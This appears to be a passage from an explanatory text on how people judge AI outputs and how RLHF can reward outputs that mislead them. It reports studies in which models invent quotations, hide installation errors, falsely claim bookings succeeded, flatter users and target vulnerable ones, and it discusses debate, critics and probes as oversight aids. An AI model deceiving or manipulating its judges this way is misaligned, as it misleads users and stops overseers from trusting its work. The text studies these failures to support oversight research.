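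Before the final test, she and the tester should write down what they can: the purpose, the faults that would rule the system out, the tasks to sample from, the number of outputs, how long she may spend on each, and the pass mark. Much of her standard will stay unwritten, and she can keep judging by recognition, but neither of them should change the rules after seeing how the system is doing.

The restaurant owner may still discover a new criterion halfway through the test. Suppose she notices that the 30th booking page never mentions allergies, and realizes that this matters to her. She judged the first 29 pages more leniently because she wasn't checking for this. She should note the new criterion, stop the test, and start again with new pages, rather than change only the verdicts she happens to remember. If she finds something dangerous, such as a page that exposes guests' phone numbers,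 she should refuse the system regardless of the plan. A fixed plan is meant to prevent a system from passing because the standard slipped, and it shouldn't force anyone to accept something they now know is harmful.

Shifts in the judge's standard are harder to deal with when she doesn't notice them. The tester can spread known-good and known-bad items through the session and compare her early verdicts on them with her late ones. In a related check, METR looked at whether its maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed several models' attempts at the same problem in separate rounds. After METR adjusted for differences between problems and models, the maintainers' acceptance rate barely changed from round to round.

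### Why verdicts used in training can't serve as the test

Verdicts take effort to collect, but reusing a model's training verdicts to test it can give a worse model the higher score. Suppose the woman looking for a flat gave 300 verdicts, and one in ten was a slip. A model that fit all 300, including the 30 slips, would score 100% when tested on them. A model that had learned her settled taste perfectly would score only about 90%, because it would disagree with the slips.

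When the system produces outputs instead of predicting verdicts, no recorded verdict covers a new output like the furniture showroom, so the tester has to go back and ask her to judge it.

Verdicts used to choose between versions also can't serve as the final test, even if no training takes place. Suppose 20 versions of a system are equally good, each producing acceptable outputs 80% of the time. If the person judges 100 outputs from each, the highest-scoring version will typically get about 87%. The extra 7 points are luck, and a new sample from that version would probably score around 80%. Attune's recorded scores would have the same weakness if used as a final test, since users record the cases that bother them and then adjust the rules until those cases come out right.

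The developer needs to set aside some tasks that nobody uses until the system is finished, then collect new verdicts on its outputs for those tasks. Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private, which prevents models from memorizing the solutions, but they let the companies that make models run the test. This doesn't fully protect the test, because a company that runs it on many versions and releases the one with the highest score is using the tasks to choose its model, even if no one there has seen them.

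## Can an output win approval without being what the person wants?

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's comparisons of video clips, as with the backflip. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people wanted a real grasp, and nothing suggests they answered carelessly, but they approved the wrong behavior because they couldn't see that it was wrong. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

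There are three ways to win undeserved approval, and a letting agent could use all of them on the woman looking for a flat. He can hide a flaw by keeping the damp wall out of the photographs. He can persuade her that the flaw doesn't count by saying that every old building has some damp. Or he can change what she wants by showing her so many damp flats that she stops minding. Hiding and persuasion produce false acceptances, because she still wants a dry flat and says yes to a damp one. If her wants have changed, the flat may meet her new standard, so checking it against what she wants now won't reveal a problem.

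### Why training gets there without intent

Training can produce outputs that mislead the judge without any plan to deceive, unlike a letting agent who deliberately hides damp. Early on, a simulated hand moves mostly at random, and some of its movements end between the camera and the object, so the hand appears to be grasping it. People prefer those clips to clips of the hand waving in empty air, so training makes similar movements more frequent. The program that controls the hand needs no information about cameras or people. A real grasp would have earned as much approval, but it takes finer control, so random movements probably produce one much less often. Training is therefore most likely to go wrong when the judge can't tell an imitation from the real thing and the imitation is easier to produce.

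The approval rate alone won't reveal that this has happened. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and a judge approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Her overall approval rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that she approves 65% of them, and changes nothing else:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 80%

Approval has risen by ten points, but the model still gets 60% of its answers right. The judge's approval has also become less informative, since 32.5% of the answers she approves are now wrong, up from 23%. If the tester corrects for her errors using rates measured before the training, the correction would wrongly put the share of right answers at 80%.

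### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this pattern in real judges. They chose two tasks with answer keys so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had determined each correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem.

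The team trained small language models with RLHF, using two rewards for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

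The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
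|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the first reward and by 18.3 on programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it failed.

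The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the outputs had changed. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which helped judges see that it was wrong. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics and quotations that people believed. Its programs became harder to follow, so judges relied more on their own quick tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clear enough for the judge to spot a missing condition. The later program passed only 33% of them but fooled the judge because it passed all three tests the judge had written.

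Flawed outputs can win approval even when the model wasn't trained to win the judges' approval. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form, and they missed well-written errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness instead of on an imitation of human approval. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward was to blame, but the kind of flaw mattered a great deal.

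### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind that paper's experiment. The code cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models didn't receive the passage. The model mostly couldn't find the right answer and the reward models had no way to identify it, so training could improve little except how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

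They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% throughout the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, and the older model or its prompt may explain the rest of the original pattern.

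The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, where Wen's team replied that popular training tools often cut long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. The team had deliberately kept the passage from the reward model because real judges rarely have time to check an answer against a long source. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes, but a weaker defense of the cuts, because a developer who wants correct answers is unlikely to withhold the text that contains them. The original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

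People did still approve more wrong answers. The 24-point increase shows what can happen when the correct answer is unavailable during training, but it is probably a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. Nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the repaired training, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had also become more convincing.

The programming result holds up better. The training cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In the LessWrong post, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment. They agree with Wen and colleagues that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is.

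### Judges who see only part of what happened

A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of judging from incomplete information. In a more ordinary case, an assistant works in the background and the user sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases.

In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software on someone's computer, and the person judges its work from a log. If the second installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the assistant has added a short instruction that discards error messages. With the message discarded, the person sees no mention of the second program and has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If they think hiding is unlikely, they will prefer the log without an error, and training will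 favor hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues compare how good the assistant's work really is for the person with how good it looks from what the person can see. Sometimes the person overestimates the work and sometimes they underestimate it. Averaged over many tasks,

how good it looks = how good it is + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the best possible assistant does work worth 6, but people underestimate it by 1, so it looks worth 5. RLHF will prefer an assistant whose work is worth 4 if people overestimate it by 3, because it looks worth 7. Whenever the assistant that looks best is not truly one of the best, people must either overestimate its work more or underestimate it less than they do the best assistant's.

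This is the core of the team's theorem, which shows that at least one of two things must occur. The first is "deceptive inflation", where an assistant looks better because people overestimate it more. The second is "overjustification", where it makes the work itself worse so that people underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that there is enough feedback for training to learn exactly what looks good.

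Overjustification is the less obvious problem. Suppose an installation produces no message when it succeeds, and a suspicious user takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped it. Training then favors an assistant that prints a long, detailed log, which the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. A judge's suspicion therefore makes hiding failures less rewarding, but it can also reward work done mainly for show.

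Unlike real judges, the judges in this model keep the same beliefs no matter how often the assistant hides things. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved wouldn't be fooled on average, but with that much knowledge they would hardly need to look at the outputs.

The log can also leave out something the user cares about. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. If the user objects to discarding errors even when nothing goes wrong, no number of verdicts on the logs will show it.

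### Training on users' thumbs

The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no personal information about its judges, but companies can also train on feedback from their users, who reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Before training, the model behaved almost entirely well in most conversations.

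Some users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, the model strongly agreed with whatever view they seemed to hold, and it encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

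Other users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users tried it. In the simulation they then had a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model gained approval by changing what the users did and how they felt when they rated it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

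Not everyone rewards harmful encouragement, so the researchers reran the drug and theft conversations with a population in which most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

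Testing a system on a sample of its users can miss this problem. A random sample of 59 conversations has a 30% chance of including none with the vulnerable 2% of users. If it does include one, that user will probably approve the output, which counts in the system's favor. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

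Blocking one way of winning approval sometimes led a model to learn another. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Users would have discovered the lie when the ticket didn't arrive, but a user who has decided to stay home may never find out that the booking failed.

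The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. Sometimes it openly discussed manipulating users, supposedly for their own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence about anything like intent. But it suggests that a model can give a well-meaning explanation for behavior it learned because users rewarded it.

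No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected bad behavior to be rewarded, so the experiments can't show how many real users would reward it. They show that if even a few users would, a model can learn during training to identify them.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, among other changes. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

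Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the update.

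The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

This is better evidence that approval can mislead a developer than a simulation is, but it comes from OpenAI and includes no figures from the user trial. OpenAI had also made several changes at once. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

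Whether the users' approval was undeserved depends partly on who the principal is. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so by the company's standard the update was a false acceptance. The users in the trial apparently enjoyed the model, and some might have said it was what they wanted. Others would probably have withdrawn their approval once they realized it would have praised almost any plan.

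### Better ratings for assistants that give in

People often say they want AI to be truthful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how reliable an assistant was with how much people liked it. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The "objective" version had to be respectful, put accuracy ahead of agreement, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft" version was supportive and criticized only gently. The "hard" version agreed with users even when they were wrong. The default version had no extra instructions.

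| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy after a user pushes for another answer | Tells both sides of a dispute they did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The versions did about equally well on general knowledge, so the instructions hadn't made any of them less capable. They differed when a simulated user kept insisting on another answer.

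In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with a randomly assigned version. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. The objective version also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

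Ratings didn't differ significantly between the default, soft and hard versions of the assistant. Making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable apparently earned no extra approval. The ratings also couldn't be used to reliably tell an assistant that was right 60% of the time under pressure from one that was right 9% of the time.

Naveed and Fain avoid concluding that people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, which had no answer key, so the study could not show anyone rating a wrong answer above a right one. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree. An assistant that disagreed more warmly might have earned better ratings, which would be good news, because tone is easier to fix than people's dislike of disagreement.

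### When the output changes the judge

The best evidence that AI systems can shift people's views comes from writing assistants that suggest the next few words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that an assistant that favored one side of an issue influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

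*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an assistant suggested text that favored one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward that side. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

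Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. The researchers tried warning some people beforehand and telling others afterwards, but Naaman told Scientific American that neither helped.

These studies measured opinions on public issues, and only shortly after the writing. A person's taste in emails or flats might be easier to shift, because less is at stake, or harder, because she has more experience with them. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistants, so the experiments show that an assistant can move people's views, but not that training for approval would produce such an assistant. Williams and colleagues come closer to showing that, though only with simulated users.

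If the same thing happens with wants, it is a serious problem for an acceptance test. Suppose an editor uses a writing assistant for six months and then judges a sample of its paragraphs. If she approves more of them than she would have at the start, her verdicts won't show whether the assistant has learned her taste or her taste has moved toward its paragraphs.

### Learning or manipulation?

Some changes in what people want are improvements. The restaurant owner who noticed that a booking page never mentioned allergies learned something about her own requirements, and a good editor changes what a writer wants from a paragraph. If a tester counted every change as manipulation, any system that taught people anything would fail the test.

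One difference is whether the change depends on a false belief. The undecided smokers went ahead without hearing about the drawbacks. A tester could tell such people what the assistant left out and ask again. If they no longer want to smoke, the assistant hadn't taught them anything about what they wanted.

That test doesn't catch true statements made for the wrong reason, and the weather in New York may really be terrible. To catch these, the tester can give the assistant the same request twice, once with a working booking tool and once with a broken one. If the assistant mentions the weather only when the tool is broken, the warning has more to do with avoiding a thumbs-down than with the user's trip.

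It also helps to compare people who used assistants with opposite biases, after both groups have read the same balanced set of arguments. If the assistants had mainly passed on information, the two groups' views should now move closer together. If they stay apart, people's views depend on which assistant they happened to get. In a simpler comparison, the Cornell experiments found that the suggestions moved people more than reading prepared arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. So the arguments themselves probably weren't the whole cause. The researchers think people were partly persuaded by having written the biased views themselves.

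Asking people whether they have learned something is less reliable. Most participants in the writing studies noticed no change, but people also pick up good habits without noticing. Enjoyment isn't a good guide either. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version got lower ratings than the default, but people were less confident at the end than at the start in 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the default. Although the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, losing some confidence after hearing a good objection is often a sign of learning.

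Manipulation can also feel the same as learning. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI was biased, but the researchers had told people it was trained for the task, so it made sense for them to take its answer seriously.

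The researchers could detect the bias because they knew how sad or happy the faces were. We have no independent measure of what someone wants. If the woman looking for a flat now says she doesn't mind damp, the closest thing to a check is to give her a surveyor's report, let her spend a winter in a damp flat, and ask her again.

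## What helps a person judge outputs correctly?

A surveyor's report would tell the woman about damp she hadn't noticed, and a winter in the flat would show her what living with it is like. Researchers have tried giving both kinds of help to people who judge AI outputs. They have also had two models argue in front of a judge, and worked out how a developer might learn from a mistaken verdict without correcting the judge. These methods address different mistakes, so a tester needs to know why the judge is making mistakes before choosing one.

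### Pointing out flaws

Judges often approve a bad output because they miss a flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a language model could help by writing critiques. People read summaries of stories and articles and listed the flaws they found. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

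That number could be misleading, because people might have adopted critiques that were wrong. To test this, the researchers had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record it. Judges found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also checked the flaws judges listed, and considered 73% valid when judges worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. The critiques helped judges find more flaws without making them noticeably less accurate, although judges with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

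In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) recommends a general version of this experiment. The tester takes a real answer, makes a second version with a subtle flaw, and shows each judge only one of the two, with or without an assistant's help. An audience member at the talk pointed out that the assistant might detect signs of editing rather than the flaw itself, which would be useless on real answers.

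A test of whether a critic helps a person judge answers should include good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. With a critic that complains about nearly everything, she accepts 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. She catches more bad answers because she has become stricter, but she is no better at telling good answers from bad ones, since the gap between the two rates is still 50 points.

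In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs for it to find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes per example. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than they did. Contractors who started from its review and edited it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

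CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were likely worse than average, and because a convincing false alarm would also lower a rating.

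Later evidence on helping people is less encouraging. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched the claims in GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also got GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who can already see the output of a system they know is usually right.

Critics may be more useful during training, when outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging the solutions without an answer key. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. When the model in training also played a critic that earned reward if the judge rejected a solution, the judge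 stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained with an answer key.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. But the method worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early attempts, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time because their length swayed the judge. The limit also made it harder for the critic to explain real flaws. No people judged the solutions, so we don't know whether long critiques would sway them too.

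### Hearing both sides

A judge who hears only from a critic may believe a false alarm. In a debate, a second model can rebut the critic. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The models could read and quote the stories, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half held skeptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments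 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
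| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, and the COVID-19 study suggests why. When a judge started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. In a debate, the judge would also have heard the case for the right answer.

The large improvement in the story study depends on the judges being unable to read the text, so every genuine quotation gave them new information. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, when debaters have no such hidden information, debate doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly. An editor judging a paragraph can see the whole paragraph, so her situation is closer to the cases with weaker results.

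The other two studies also leave some doubt. Among skeptical judges in the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over the adviser was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2026 study, only about 90 people judged after a debate, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and could still be the result of guessing. People who start out wrong more often than right would also improve if the debate just confused them into guessing at random.

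Judges' confidence helps identify the better verdicts. In a larger group from the 2026 study, 61% of judges were right after a debate, but among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A tester could set aside the less confident verdicts and ask for another output, much as Christiano suggests for hard cases. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Combining votes makes sense for questions of fact, but when the tester is trying to measure a single principal's taste, it would mix that taste with other people's.

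When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive debaters, AI judges became more accurate, whereas selecting for more persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate. The debate result eases the worry that better debaters would simply be better at defending wrong answers, at least when a genuine quotation can settle the question.

### Waiting for the consequences

A judge can hear both sides and still not know how a choice will turn out. In ordinary RLHF, people rate an assistant at the end of a conversation, when they can only predict the consequences of its advice. The assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS*, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes collecting the rating later.

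In their main example, a shopper asks an assistant about televisions and decides whether to buy one. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering whether the television has the 8K resolution they needed. The shopper rates the assistant only after seeing this outcome. A false claim can persuade the shopper to buy the wrong television, but it doesn't change the simulated outcome of that purchase.

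For training, another language model simulated the shoppers. The researchers then tested the resulting assistants with 200 people, each of whom had a requirement the product had to meet. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
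|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets it. The two assistants would have scored about equally on an acceptance test that ended with the conversation, even though one led people to much worse purchases.

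The experiment favored hindsight because the researchers had assigned the requirements and could look up whether a product met them. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so an assistant that talked them out of a suitable television would have kept their approval. A simulation also includes only the consequences that a person or model predicts. For example, a simulated month in the flat would help the woman only if it included a Friday night. Real experience would cover more, but it takes longer, and by then her wants may have changed.

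### Working out what the judge believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests a way to learn from mistaken verdicts. If people approved of the simulated robot hand because they believed it was grasping the ball, their approval is evidence that they want grasping. The developer should therefore reward grasping, not the hand's actual position.

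As in the island test, each feature of an output has a weight, w. Let b be how much of a feature the judge believes is present, and a how much is actually present. Then

judge's rating = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

true worth to the judge = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The developer uses the ratings and the judge's beliefs to solve the first equation for the weights, then puts those weights into the second.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a reviewer rates programs and cares about only two features, whether the program works and whether it has a security hole. She gives 5 to a working program because she doesn't notice its security hole. She believes she is rating a program that works and has no hole, so "works" has a weight of 5. She gives −3 to another working program whose hole she does notice, so a hole must have a weight of −8, since 5 − 8 = −3. The first program is therefore also worth −3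 to her, although she rated it 5. A developer who ignored her beliefs would have two programs with the same features and contradictory ratings.

If she had never noticed a security hole in any program, her ratings would contain no information about how much she minds them, and would even be consistent with her liking them. Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the judge's true values if her beliefs vary enough across outputs. Roughly, she can miss a relevant feature some of the time, but she has to notice each one at least sometimes, and in combinations that let the developer work out how much weight she gives each.

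It also requires someone to know both what the judge believed and what was really there. Lang and Forré propose using a highly capable language model's internal activity as the features. To approximate the judge's beliefs, a developer could give that model only what the judge saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. The work is theoretical, and they did not test any of these ideas.

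A wrong guess about the judge's beliefs could be harmful. Suppose the woman saw the damp patch and didn't mind it. A system that assumes she missed it will predict that she would hate the flat, and will overrule her real preference. For a single important verdict, it is safer to ask her what she noticed.

### Checking without the judge

Some evidence doesn't depend on the judge's impression. In the shopping study, the product data showed which purchases met the requirement, whatever the shoppers thought of the assistant. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the answer key showed that accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose. The restaurant owner could count no-shows before and after she starts using the new booking page.

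Such measurements cover only part of what people want. A count of no-shows, for example, doesn't measure whether the page suits the restaurant. Like verdicts, these measurements are poor evidence once a model has been trained on them, so a developer should reserve some for checking.

The activity inside the model is another source of evidence. A language model produces long lists of numbers at each stage of processing text. Researchers can record these numbers for statements they know to be true or false and look for a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two groups. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes use internal activity to predict whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was false. A probe might therefore flag an invented quotation that a judge found convincing.

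Researchers disagree about what these probes detect, and a probe that works on simple facts may fail on a long argument. A tester should therefore treat a probe's warning as a reason to recheck an output, not as proof that something is wrong with it.

Even a perfect probe would provide evidence about the model, not about what the principal wants. It might show that an assistant had information about the nightclub and left it out, but the woman would still have to decide how much she minds the noise.

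### When there is no answer key

The experiments on critiques, debate and hindsight could measure whether people judged better because the researchers knew the planted flaw, the right answer or the product's resolution. Nobody has a correct answer for whether a reader should like a story. A critic that calls the story slow may change her verdict by helping her notice something that would have bothered her anyway, or it may change her verdict without helping her, by turning her against a slow story she would have loved.

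*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group that ran the 2026 debate experiment, tested debate on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The researchers couldn't calculate accuracy, but they could see influences unrelated to the merits. Models often switched sides after reading that the judge held views opposed to their usual answer. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored whichever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. The judge was an AI model, so people might behave differently. On a question of taste, a tester could see that speaking order changed the verdicts but couldn't check whether it made them less accurate, as they could on a question of fact.

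A trial of an aid for such questions would have to measure something other than accuracy. To test whether a critic helps people judge short stories, researchers could randomly give readers no critic, one that comments mostly on pace, or one that comments mostly on style, and ensure that all the comments are accurate. Everyone would judge the same stories, then reread and judge them again a month later without comments.

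The researchers would first measure how often people's original verdicts match their later ones. If 75% match without a critic and 85% match with one, the critic may be helping people reach the opinion they eventually settle on. But the numbers would be the same if the critic had permanently changed their taste.

To tell these apart, the researchers would compare the later verdicts of people who had different critics. Suppose 60% of readers who had the style critic like a certain slow story a month later, compared with 30% of those who had the pace critic. Then their verdicts depend heavily on which critic they happened to get, even though neither critic said anything false. As with writing assistants that have opposite biases, the researchers could then show each group the other critic's comments, so that both have the same information, and see whether the gap closes. It would also help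 to record which author each reader chooses next, because people may repeat an opinion they no longer act on.

This design doesn't work well for a single principal, because a comment about pace on one story will affect how she reads the next. She would have to rely on trials with other people to choose a critic. She can still write down her verdict before reading the critique. The tester can then see which verdicts she changed after reading it and ask her why.
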